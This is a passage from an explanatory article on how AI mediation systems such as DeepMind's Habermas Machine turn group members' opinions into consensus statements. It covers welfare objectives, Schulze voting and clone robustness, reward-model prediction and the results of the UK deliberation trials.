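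Unscaled scores could account for the odd result on egalitarian welfare. If one member's scores were offset well below the others', the egalitarian rule would have selected that person's favourite draft, regardless of who was least satisfied. When all scores are positive and large compared with the gaps between drafts, the Nash product ranks drafts in nearly the same order as the mean, so the Nash and utilitarian choices would mostly coincide. If some scores were negative, the Nash choices could have been close to arbitrary.

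Prediction error also favors the mean over the minimum. Averaging five predictions with independent errors gives less than half the error of a single prediction, because the errors partly cancel. The minimum depends on one person's predicted score, so it carries that prediction's full error. It also tends to select the person whose score the model has underestimated most. If the predictions are noisy enough, a rule that maximizes the predicted minimum can therefore achieve a lower actual minimum than one that maximizes the predicted mean.

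The published result isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers could test them with the logged scores. Counting how often the three rules chose the same draft would test the first two. To test the third, researchers could subtract each member's average score over the 16 drafts and rerank the drafts. This removes the arbitrary constants, but it also removes any real difference between a member who likes all the drafts and one who dislikes them all. In the worked example, subtracting the averages makes the minimum rule select B instead of C, because the worst-off member is now the one furthest below their own average.

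### Writing a statement token by token

The 2022 system applies a welfare objective only to finished drafts, whereas Blair and Larson apply one while the statement is being written. They model the writing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, with a separate reward for each member of the group. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token to it. The process ends when it selects an end marker.

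These rewards don't require a trained reward model. A language model prompted with one member's opinion assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the logarithm of that probability is the member's reward for the token. The rewards for a complete statement $X$ add up to the logarithm of $P_i(X)$, the probability that member $i$'s model would write that statement. Blair and Larson use these rewards in one method that draws a statement at random and another that produces a single text.

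In the random version, the system chooses a lottery $p$ over all possible statements so as to maximise Nash welfare:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_{X} p(X)\,P_i(X)\right)$$

A simplified case shows why the product of utilities suits a lottery over statements. Two people want statement X and a third wants statement Y, and each values the preferred statement at 1 and the other at 0. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing X. Maximising the sum of expected utilities sets $p$ to 1, while maximising the minimum sets it to one half. Maximising the product, or Nash welfare, is equivalent to maximising $2\log p + \log(1-p)$, which gives X a probability of two thirds and Y one third, in proportion to their numbers of supporters.

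The Nash lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no subgroup has grounds to object to it. Each subgroup controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the members, and it has grounds to object if it could use that share to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. The utilitarian lottery is unstable because it gives the third person nothing, and that person alone could secure Y with probability one third. The egalitarian lottery is unstable because it gives the two supporters of X only a one-half probability of X, and they could secure two thirds. Blair and Larson use the general theorem that a lottery maximising Nash welfare is always in the core.

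To write text from the lottery, the system picks each token with the probability that the lottery assigns to statements continuing that way:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{probability of all statements that begin with } s \text{ and then } a}{\text{probability of all statements that begin with } s}$$

If X begins with "We" and Y with "No", the first token is "We" two thirds of the time. Blair and Larson prove that this rule for choosing tokens, the stochastic policy, reproduces the lottery exactly.

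Probabilities also avoid two of the problems with the 2022 scores: they are never negative, and the Nash lottery doesn't change if one member's model assigns much smaller probabilities than another's to every statement. But the calculation needs the full set of complete statements, and even with only two options per token, a 50-token text has about a thousand trillion possible versions. Blair and Larson tested stability on an artificial tree with three options at each of four steps, or 81 sequences, using random vectors in place of opinions. Unlike the utilitarian policy, the Nash policy stayed stable however polarised the simulated members were. For longer texts, they suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens from a limited set, but then the guarantee covers only the statements that remain. They also prove that this restriction can make Nash welfare worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

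A more basic difficulty is that a consensus system gives the group only one statement. The lottery is fair before the draw, but in the example it may leave two of the three people with a statement they value at zero.

### Searching for a single egalitarian statement

For a single text, Blair and Larson therefore use the egalitarian objective, which favors the statement that maximizes the lowest log-probability across members. They search for it approximately in two ways. Finite lookahead examines all continuations up to a few tokens long, keeps the first token of the best one and repeats the process. A search that considers only one token at a time tends to pick noncommittal words and may miss a sentence that starts controversially and then adds a qualification. Beam search keeps a fixed number of promising partial texts, four in the main test, and extends them together. In both methods,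 a language model then tidies up the result, so the final wording can differ from what the search selected.

The main test used three questions and their written opinions from the Habermas Machine dataset, with three runs per method. Blair and Larson measured each statement's perplexity under the model representing the worst-off member. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens. Beam search averaged 2.87 and finite lookahead 4.18. Choosing the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35, a prompted imitation of the Habermas Machine 9.67, and the original machine's statements 15.69.

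The advantage is large, but the measure favours the new methods because the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote their statements, represented the members and computed the perplexity. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this difference may explain the last figure. Their appendix repeats the comparison on five questions, with another small model, Gemma 2 9B, as the writer. It adds perplexities computed by Llama and a judgment by GPT-4.1, which ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each member. The last column gives the worst rank each method's statement received in any member's ranking, averaged over the questions.

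| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank of six (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas procedure, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Simple reranking of 50 drafts did best on every measure. The Habermas procedure, which does not select for perplexity, had much worse perplexity, but GPT-4.1 ranked it about the same as beam search and the best of five drafts. Finite lookahead had the worst rank despite its low perplexity.

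No participants rated these statements. Blair and Larson did check the likelihood measure against ratings from 42 participants in Fish and colleagues' abortion study, each of whom had rated five statements. The correlation rose when the model received more of a person's written opinion, but was still fairly low with the full text. That isn't surprising, since people can agree with a sentence they would never have written, and generic sentences are easy for any model to predict.

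A test on 41 opinions about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, illustrates the second problem. Beam search got a perplexity of 3.29 with a statement that listed housing, public transport, mental health and roads, and called for an inclusive community. The Habermas-style statement got 14.08, but it included more specific proposals, such as traffic cameras and protection for tenants. This was a single run, and it doesn't show which text the residents would have preferred. Still, an egalitarian search over likelihoods could tend towards statements that nobody objects to because they commit the group to very little.

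### What people regard as the best compromise

None of this shows which objective a group would want if the scores were reliable. Moore and colleagues asked US adults on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk to read about three groups of equal size and choose the "best compromise" from three proposals for a local health department. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for the first group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while another cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

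When the two rules disagreed, people mostly chose the proposal favoured by the product. Without visual aids, 116 of 216 responses matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest chose the third proposal. Other participants saw a chart whose area represented the sum, a chart whose volume represented the product, or both charts. In each of these three conditions, at least 145 of 216 responses matched the product, even when participants saw only the chart of the sum. The results without charts are less reliable because many participants probably struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses in that condition chose it, compared with 44 expected from guessing.

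A Rawlsian would also favor equal shares, and in the medical-cost example the minimum selects the same proposal as the product. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with the minimum in cases where they disagree, and again found a strong preference for the product. The product also beat a sum with an inequality penalty, at every penalty strength for which the two rules gave different answers. Earlier experiments they cite found that people prefer the sum to the minimum. These results suggest that people want a compromise to protect the worst-off group, but will accept a somewhat lower minimum if the others gain enough.

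An operator could ask a language model to choose the compromise without giving it a formula. The choices of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the product rule even more often than people's did. But in the simpler scenarios where both rules gave the same answer, it beat chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Newer models may well do better.

The study supports B over A and C in the worked example, but it doesn't show that the Nash product is safe to use with a reward model for consensus statements. The study measured outcomes in dollars, minutes and years, which have the same units for every group and a zero that means no improvement. Moore and colleagues also kept every outcome at 1 or more because they considered the product unreliable below that. Predicted endorsement scores have neither a common unit nor a meaningful zero. The participants were also outsiders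 comparing benefits, and every proposal gave every group some benefit. A consensus statement, however, can attribute to someone a view they reject.

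## How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, turns people's scores into rankings and holds an election, which avoids comparing one person's scores with another's. Tessler and colleagues named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. A reward model predicts how each group member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members themselves rank only the few statements that win these simulated elections.

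### The generator and the reward model

Both models are again versions of Chinchilla. The generator is the 70-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. The team collected its data between January and August 2023, and the generator's training data came from 578 groups, in which 2,473 people discussed 1,630 questions. The training data include members' opinions and their critiques of earlier statements, so the model learned both to write statements and to revise them.

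The personalised reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla, one-fiftieth the size of the generator. The 2022 team had derived its training pairs from agreement ratings, but Tessler and colleagues used rankings. They fitted the same Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two statements' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. They also trained the reward model to predict whether participants had rated a statement's quality as high or low.

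### From sixteen drafts to one statement

For each question, a group of up to five people goes through the following steps, which take about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes an opinion in private. The generator reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. The reward model scores the 16 candidates for each member, and the system sorts them into that member's predicted ranking.
3. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one candidate.
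4. The system repeats this process with new drafts until it has four winners.
5. The members rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method selects the group's initial statement.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The generator reads the critiques, the opinions and the initial statement, and writes revised candidates. The system selects among them as before, except that the reward model now also reads each member's critique.
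7. The members rank the revised statements. They then choose between the winning revised statement and the initial one.

For a group of five, each round involves 64 drafts and 320 predicted scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 candidates as an example of a larger batch.

Members can use their own votes to reject a statement that the reward model wrongly predicted they would like, but they can't bring back a draft that lost in a simulated election. Repeating the simulation four times doesn't fully solve this, since all four runs use the same reward model and the same opinions. If the model's predictions are wrong for one person, they will probably be wrong in every run, and all four finalists may leave out that person's view. That person can use the critique to correct the mistake in the second round.

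### The Schulze method

The Schulze method starts by comparing the candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats every other candidate one to one, it wins. Such a candidate is called a Condorcet winner, and often there is one. The difficulty arises when the majorities form a cycle, as they do with these nine ballots:

| Number of ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
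| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Every candidate loses to another, so the majorities alone don't determine a winner.

The method resolves the cycle by looking at chains of wins. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines it in terms of margins. The margin of $x$ over $y$ is the number of people who rank $x$ above $y$ minus the number who rank $y$ above $x$:

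$$M_{xy} = n_{xy} - n_{yx}$$

A chain from $x$ to $y$ is a sequence of candidates that begins with $x$ and ends with $y$. Its strength is the smallest margin between any two neighbours in the sequence. The method finds the strongest chain from every candidate to every other, and $x$ wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain to $x$.

A computer can find all the strongest chains by starting with the direct margins, setting $S_{xy} = M_{xy}$. It then takes each candidate $z$ in turn as a possible intermediate step and updates every pair:

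$$S_{xy} \leftarrow \max\bigl(S_{xy},\ \min(S_{xz}, S_{zy})\bigr)$$

For 16 candidates this takes 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 updates, which is a trivial amount of work. In the example, the margins around the cycle are 5, 3 and 1, and the strongest chains are as follows:

| Pair | Strongest chain forward | Strength | Strongest chain back | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B | 5 | B → C → A | 1 |
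| A and C | A → B → C | 3 | C → A | 1 |
| B and C | B → C | 3 | C → A → B | 1 |

A wins because its chains to B and C are both stronger than their chains back to A. C beat A directly, but by only one vote, while each step in A's indirect chain to C has a margin of at least three votes. In a cycle of three, the method in effect drops the narrowest majority.

### Ties in groups of five

Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the method always produces a single winner if no two pairs of candidates have the same margin. It is reasonable to expect distinct margins in an election with thousands of voters. But when five people rank all 16 candidates, each of the 120 pairs must have a margin of 1, 3 or 5, so many pairs have the same margin.

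With three candidates, a cycle among five voters always ends in a tie. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each win needs at least three supporters, so the three wins together need at least nine expressions of support. No voter can support all three wins, because that would mean ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, so five voters can supply at most ten. Therefore, either all three wins are 3 to 2, or one is 4 to 1 and the other two are 3 to 2.

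In the first case, every chain has a strength of 1, so all three candidates tie. In the second case, if A beats B by 4 to 1, A ranks above B. But the chain from A to C passes through B's narrow win over C, so its strength is only 1. C's direct win over A also has a strength of 1, so A and C tie for first place.

Five ballots can produce the second case: two people rank A > B > C, one ranks B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. The winner then depends on the tie-breaking rule. Drawing lots gives A and C equal chances. Picking one ballot at random and following its order gives C a 60% chance, because three of the five people rank C above A. A rule that favours the candidate with the biggest single victory picks A.

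*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) has a chapter on tie-breaking. The article on the Habermas Machine names the Schulze method but gives no tie-breaking rule in its main text. Anyone who builds such a system for small groups should publish the rule, since otherwise the members can't check why one statement won.

How often this matters depends on how varied the rankings are. If every ranking of three statements were equally likely, about 7% of five-person groups would have a cycle. Real preferences are more alike, which should make cycles rarer, but having 16 statements instead of three creates more opportunities for them. With five voters, a cycle of four statements can still have a single winner. In groups of four, ties can arise without a cycle, because the group can split two against two over a pair of statements.

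### Near-copies and vote-splitting

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because very similar statements can't split the vote under it. The problem is easiest to see in plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose that five people prefer statement Y and four prefer statement X. Y wins. Now the generator adds Y′, which makes the same proposal in slightly different words:

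| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Y | Y′ | X |
| 2 | Y′ | Y | X |
| 4 | X | Y | Y′ |

X now wins the plurality vote with four votes, against three for Y and two for Y′. A majority still prefers either version of Y to X but splits its votes between the two. Under the Schulze method, Y beats X by 5 to 4 and Y′ by 7 to 2, so Y wins as before.

Y and Y′ are clones, meaning every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether a non-clone candidate wins or whether the winner is one of the clones. Removing a clone may still change which clone wins.

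Some rules have the opposite problem and reward copying. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. If X and Y are the only candidates and five of nine voters prefer Y, Y wins by 5 points to 4. If a copy of X, called X′, is added and everybody ranks it just below X, the five supporters of Y rank Y, X, X′ and the other four rank X, X′, Y. X then gets 13 points, Y gets 10 and X′ gets 4, so the minority's statement wins because a slightly worse copy of it was added. The Schulze method still selects Y, which beats both versions of X by 5 to 4.

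The Habermas Machine's drafts are more likely to be near-copies of one another than human candidates in an election are, because the same model writes them all from the same opinions. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the generator's only safeguard prevented it from suggesting exactly the same statement more than once, which would not stop it from rewording the same compromise. With plurality voting, the result could depend on how many versions of each position the generator happened to write.

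### Approximate clones

The guarantee applies only when every voter ranks the two texts next to each other. A reward model is unlikely to produce such ballots. For one member, it may score two paraphrases at 3.1 and 2.8 and an unrelated draft at 2.9, which puts the draft between them on that member's ballot.

Delemazure studied how well the guarantee holds when clones are only approximate. He proved that, with four or more candidates, the Schulze method can violate it even if only a tiny share of voters rank the near-clones apart. In the 1,000-voter version of his construction, 987 voters rank A and B next to each other and 13 do not. A wins when both are on the ballot, C wins if B is removed, and D wins if A is removed. B's presence helps A because A's strongest chain to C runs through B.

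With only three candidates, at least one of the two approximate clones can always be removed without changing whether one of them wins or which other candidate does, as long as the method produces a single winner. The same holds in larger elections with an odd number of voters if the cycle at the top includes at most three candidates. Serious failures therefore require a fairly complicated pattern of majorities. Delemazure also examined three datasets of real votes, from Scottish local elections, figure skating, and 2,581 Habermas Machine elections in which five people ranked four statements. Across these datasets, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result.

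In elections this small, however, rankings are weak evidence that two texts are similar. Each ranking of four statements places three of the six possible pairs next to each other, so at least one pair must be adjacent on three or more of the five ballots, even if all four statements take completely different positions. Comparing the texts is a better way to check whether the generator is producing copies.

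Near-copies can also distort a reward model before any election takes place. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines the usual method, which fits a single reward function to comparisons from many people. This function ranks texts by the average share of comparisons they win, much like the Borda count, so adding near-duplicates to the training data can change the scores substantially even though the duplicates add almost no information about what people want. The paper's remedy gives less weight in training to texts that resemble others in the dataset. In a test with language models as annotators, adding clones changed the scores much less under this weighting than under the standard method. The Habermas Machine should be less exposed to this problem because its reward model reads each person's opinion.

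Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, question whether independence of clones is desirable here. They imagine a generator that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as one candidate, so the insulting statement wins. Chooi and colleagues would rather treat the insult's rarity among the drafts as a sign that it is a fringe position. This is a serious objection, but it relies on the generator's output being a fair guide to what is fringe. If the generator is biased toward one view and writes 99 versions of it, a group would want the rule to ignore the repetition.

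### What rankings gain and lose

Rankings avoid the scaling problems of the 2022 system because shifting or stretching one person's scores doesn't change that person's ranking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that participants may be able to sway score-based rules more easily by overstating how much they like or dislike an option.

The election does not account for how strongly people feel, and the Schulze method makes this worse for minorities. Chooi and colleagues describe the method as inherently majoritarian. If three of five members rank a statement first, it wins even if they barely prefer it and the other two reject it outright. Other ranking-based rules protect minorities better, and a designer could switch to one without retraining either model.

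Rankings also discard the reward model's uncertainty. The Habermas Machine uses each person's most likely ranking, so a tiny predicted preference counts as a full vote. Suppose statement A leads statement B by 0.1 points for three members, and B leads A by 2 points for the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the first three has a 52.5% chance of preferring A, and each of the other two has an 88% chance of preferring B. A still wins the simulated election 3 to 2. If the five people chose independently with these probabilities, A would win a majority only about 24% of the time.

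A system could keep this information by simulating many elections with ballots drawn from the predicted probabilities, then choosing the candidate that wins most often. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a similar system that considers a range of possible preferences for each person and its confidence in each. This would still not measure how much people care, but it would prevent three near-guesses from outweighing two confident predictions.

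### How well the reward model predicts rankings

Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare a predicted ranking to a vote cast on someone's behalf. If the reward model predicts some members' rankings less accurately than others', the effect is like giving those members a confusing ballot. The researchers warn that this could happen to people who struggle to put their views into words or who write most naturally in non-standard English. As one remedy, they propose showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

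In the 2024 article, Tessler and colleagues found that their small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and more modern model that they prompted without any further training. This was probably because the small model had been trained on thousands of rankings of this kind of statement, while Gemini's predictions relied on a prompt. The small model also had an advantage because the people and texts in the test were much like those in its training data. The researchers expected that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the results further.

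Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about what a prompted model could do in 2026. More recent evidence comes from different tasks. In the chatbot tests of *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as poorly as the small reward models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* reports much better results for personalised reward models, which ordered 86–91% of response pairs correctly. But it tested them on three cohorts, representing the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose true reward functions the researchers already knew. Real people's preferences are probably harder to recover. Even at 90% accuracy, a predicted ballot with 16 candidates would misorder about 12 of its 120 pairs.

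## What the Habermas Machine trials found

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in seven experiments on people in the UK in 2023. Three of the experiments repeated the same main task with new participants. The researchers registered their sample sizes, exclusion rules and primary analyses in advance.

| Experiment | Participants | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Human mediator | 439, plus 155 outside raters | The machine's statements with statements written by people |
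| Main task (three cohorts) | 1,692 in 349 groups | Initial with revised statements, and the full machine with versions missing a part |
| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions that used the group's critiques with revisions that ignored them |
| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Mediation with simply reading one another's opinions |
| Citizens' assembly | 200 | The main task again, with a representative sample |

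These experiments involved 3,103 people. Tessler and colleagues report a total of 5,734, which probably also includes the people whose ratings trained the machine. The researchers recruited only the 200 assembly members to match the UK population, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus, worth up to about half their base pay, for statements that the group preferred. The other members wrote opinions on four questions, then compared the mediator's statement on each question with the machine's. This experiment had no critique round, so neither statement was revised.

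Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's in 56% of comparisons. The estimated share was 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%) in a statistical model that accounted for repeated judgments by the same people. The machine's statements also had 36% greater odds of a higher endorsement rating and 54% greater odds of a higher quality rating.

The machine had a modest lead over amateur mediators, who came from the same pool as the other participants, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The machine had learned from thousands of ratings by similar people and could choose among 16 drafts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how it would compare with a professional mediator. The machine's clearest practical advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that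 a human facilitator could edit first drafts from the machine before the group reads them.

The machine's statements were longer than the mediators', averaging 126 words to 105, even though the researchers had run several pilots to find ways of getting the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and their ratings of endorsement and quality. When Tessler and colleagues adjusted for it statistically, the machine still led in endorsement ratings. They don't make the same claim in the main article about the rankings, which are the source of the 56% figure, so some of that lead may be due to length. The extra length isn't necessarily a flaw in the comparison, because a longer statement has room for more people's points. But the machine might not keep its full advantage if an operator wanted short statements.

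The 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of statement in how fairly they summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view or how polarising they were. Only the result for clarity and informativeness would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine qualities at once.

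The one-page summary published with the article lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages with these raters, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. The raters more often suspected the human mediators of putting in their own views, although they did not think the machine gave a fairer account of what the group had written.

### What the critiques and the trained parts added

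In the main task, groups discussed three questions in an hour, this time with a critique round. In their final choice between the initial and revised statements, participants preferred the revised one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The preference remained after adjusting for statement length.

The critique-exclusion experiment tested whether people favour a revised statement simply because they see it last and have put more work into it. All 245 participants wrote critiques, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. Participants saw both kinds of statement at the same stage and after the same effort. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, and the difference again remained after adjusting for length. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques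 improves the result, although some of the preference may come from people recognising their own words, as in the 2022 exclusion test.

The main task also included ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The *Habermas Machine* explainer lists four versions:

- the full machine
- the fine-tuned generator without a simulated election
- the original Chinchilla model with a simulated election
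- the original model with neither

According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning on quality had accounted for much of the advantage over the prompted models. The later result is stronger evidence that predicting each person's response helps.

In one session described in the explainer, these versions competed to write a statement on whether voting should be compulsory. The full machine won the first round with a statement that acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. The statement also proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. The second-round winner, from the fine-tuned generator without a simulated election, changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended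 up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed but had stopped taking part by the critique phase, so there was no critique from them that could have moved the statement towards their view.

### Whether groups moved closer together

A group can accept a statement without anybody changing their mind. To measure changes in opinion, the researchers turned each question into a claim, such as "Taxes are too high", and asked participants how far they agreed with it before and after the whole session. They then calculated a group agreement index:

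$$A = 100 \times \frac{|n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group, including any who are neutral. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20, a 4 to 1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The index depends only on which side each person is on, so it doesn't change when someone moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

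Agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, or about eight on average. When one person in a 3 to 2 split joins the majority, the split becomes 4 to 1 and agreement rises by 40 points. An average rise of eight points would therefore result if one person made this switch in one discussion out of five and nothing changed in the others. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

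Participants themselves reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Even so, in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Many apparently thought the statement expressed their existing view better than their own text did.

The opinion-exposure experiment tested whether reading other people's arguments could have this effect without a mediator. Its 372 participants rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index showed no clear change (it fell by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. The full procedure therefore did more than reading opinions alone. But because these participants also wrote no critiques, the comparison can't separate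 the effect of the statements from the effect of criticising them. It also provides little evidence about live discussion, in which people can answer one another.

Human mediators seem to have had much the same effect on opinions as the machine. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation in general, in which a mediator hears each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The evidence is limited because participants in that experiment read a statement from each source in every round, but this explanation is more plausible than a persuasive power unique to the machine. It would also mean that the critique round isn't essential for convergence.

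The researchers also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later position followed the others' initial positions. They take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground helps people shift their views. The shift could also cause the endorsement, since someone already moving toward the group's view will find its statement easier to endorse.

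Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which may have affected how they judged them. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, the MINT research group's summary of a letter to the journal by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, people's trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method or model tuning. If participants thought the machine was more objective than it is, they may have given its statements more weight than they would have given the same words from a person. Researchers could test this by giving different groups identical statements and changing only the named author.

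### How much weight minorities received

A rise in agreement would not be an achievement if the machine simply wrote down the majority's view and the others gave in. Tessler and colleagues therefore measured where each group statement stood between the members' opinions. They used Sentence-T5, a sentence encoder that turns a text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

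For each question, the researchers embedded a text that agreed with the claim ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagreed. The line between these two points is the position axis. They projected every opinion and group statement onto it, which gives each text a single position score. They then looked for the weighted average of the members' scores that best reproduced the score of the group statement:

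$$p(s) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p(o_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $p(s)$ is the position score of the group statement, $p(o_i)$ is the position score of member $i$'s opinion, and $w_i$ is the weight of that opinion. The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The researchers estimated the weights across many groups with the same kind of split, such as four against one, then averaged the results.

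Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, and it rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues propose that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that these critiques bring the second statement closer to the minority's view.

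If the disagreeing text scores 0 and the agreeing text scores 1, and the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's 0.2, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at about 0.58. The revision therefore moves the statement toward the minority by 7% of the distance between the two groups' averages.

Over the same sessions, people's opinions moved towards the majority. Members disagreed at the start in 803 of the 1,047 main-task rounds. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues take the minority's gains as a sign that the group statements did not simply favour the majority. Some of these gains were probably noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In a group split 4 to 1, four people could switch to the minority side by chance and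 only one could switch to the majority, so random switching would make minorities grow more often than majorities. Majorities grew more often instead, so the drift towards them is probably real.

A statement can give the minority more than its share of weight and still draw people towards the majority. In the example, a minority member at 0.2 and a majority member at 0.8 who fully adopted the revised statement would both move to 0.58, but only the minority member would cross the midpoint. The group agreement index counts only changes of side, so it would miss the majority member's compromise.

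The researchers also checked whether people shifted simply because they had read many statements that leaned towards the majority. Groups that saw a larger share of such statements did not move significantly further (estimate 0.058, standard error 0.07). Tessler and colleagues conclude that the content of the statements caused the change, but a null result cannot establish this. Participants may also have moved because they learned from a group statement what most of the others thought, and one statement would be enough for that.

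The embedding analysis is useful evidence that the machine did not regularly ignore dissenters, because the weight it gave them was not near zero. The machine also rarely took a more extreme position than anyone in the group, since 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. But the measure of position is rough. The scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the claim, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. Averaging over many groups can also hide some in which the minority received almost no weight.

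A position score doesn't show what the minority gets from a statement. One text might reject compulsory voting and only mention that some members see its benefits. Another might reject it but adopt the minority's proposal for raising turnout, and the two could still have similar scores. A vague text could also score between the camps because it takes no clear position. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas, not just a mixture of the original opinions. The outside raters judged inclusion more directly and found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view, though they judged statements that had not been through a critique round. A direct test of fair treatment would compare how strongly minority and majority members of the same groups endorsed the revised statements.

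### The citizens' assembly

To check their results on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and followed the same procedure as the main task. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase. The machine does not check facts either, so if members' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too.

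Endorsement was about as high as in the crowdsourced groups, and the agreement index again rose significantly. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
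| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

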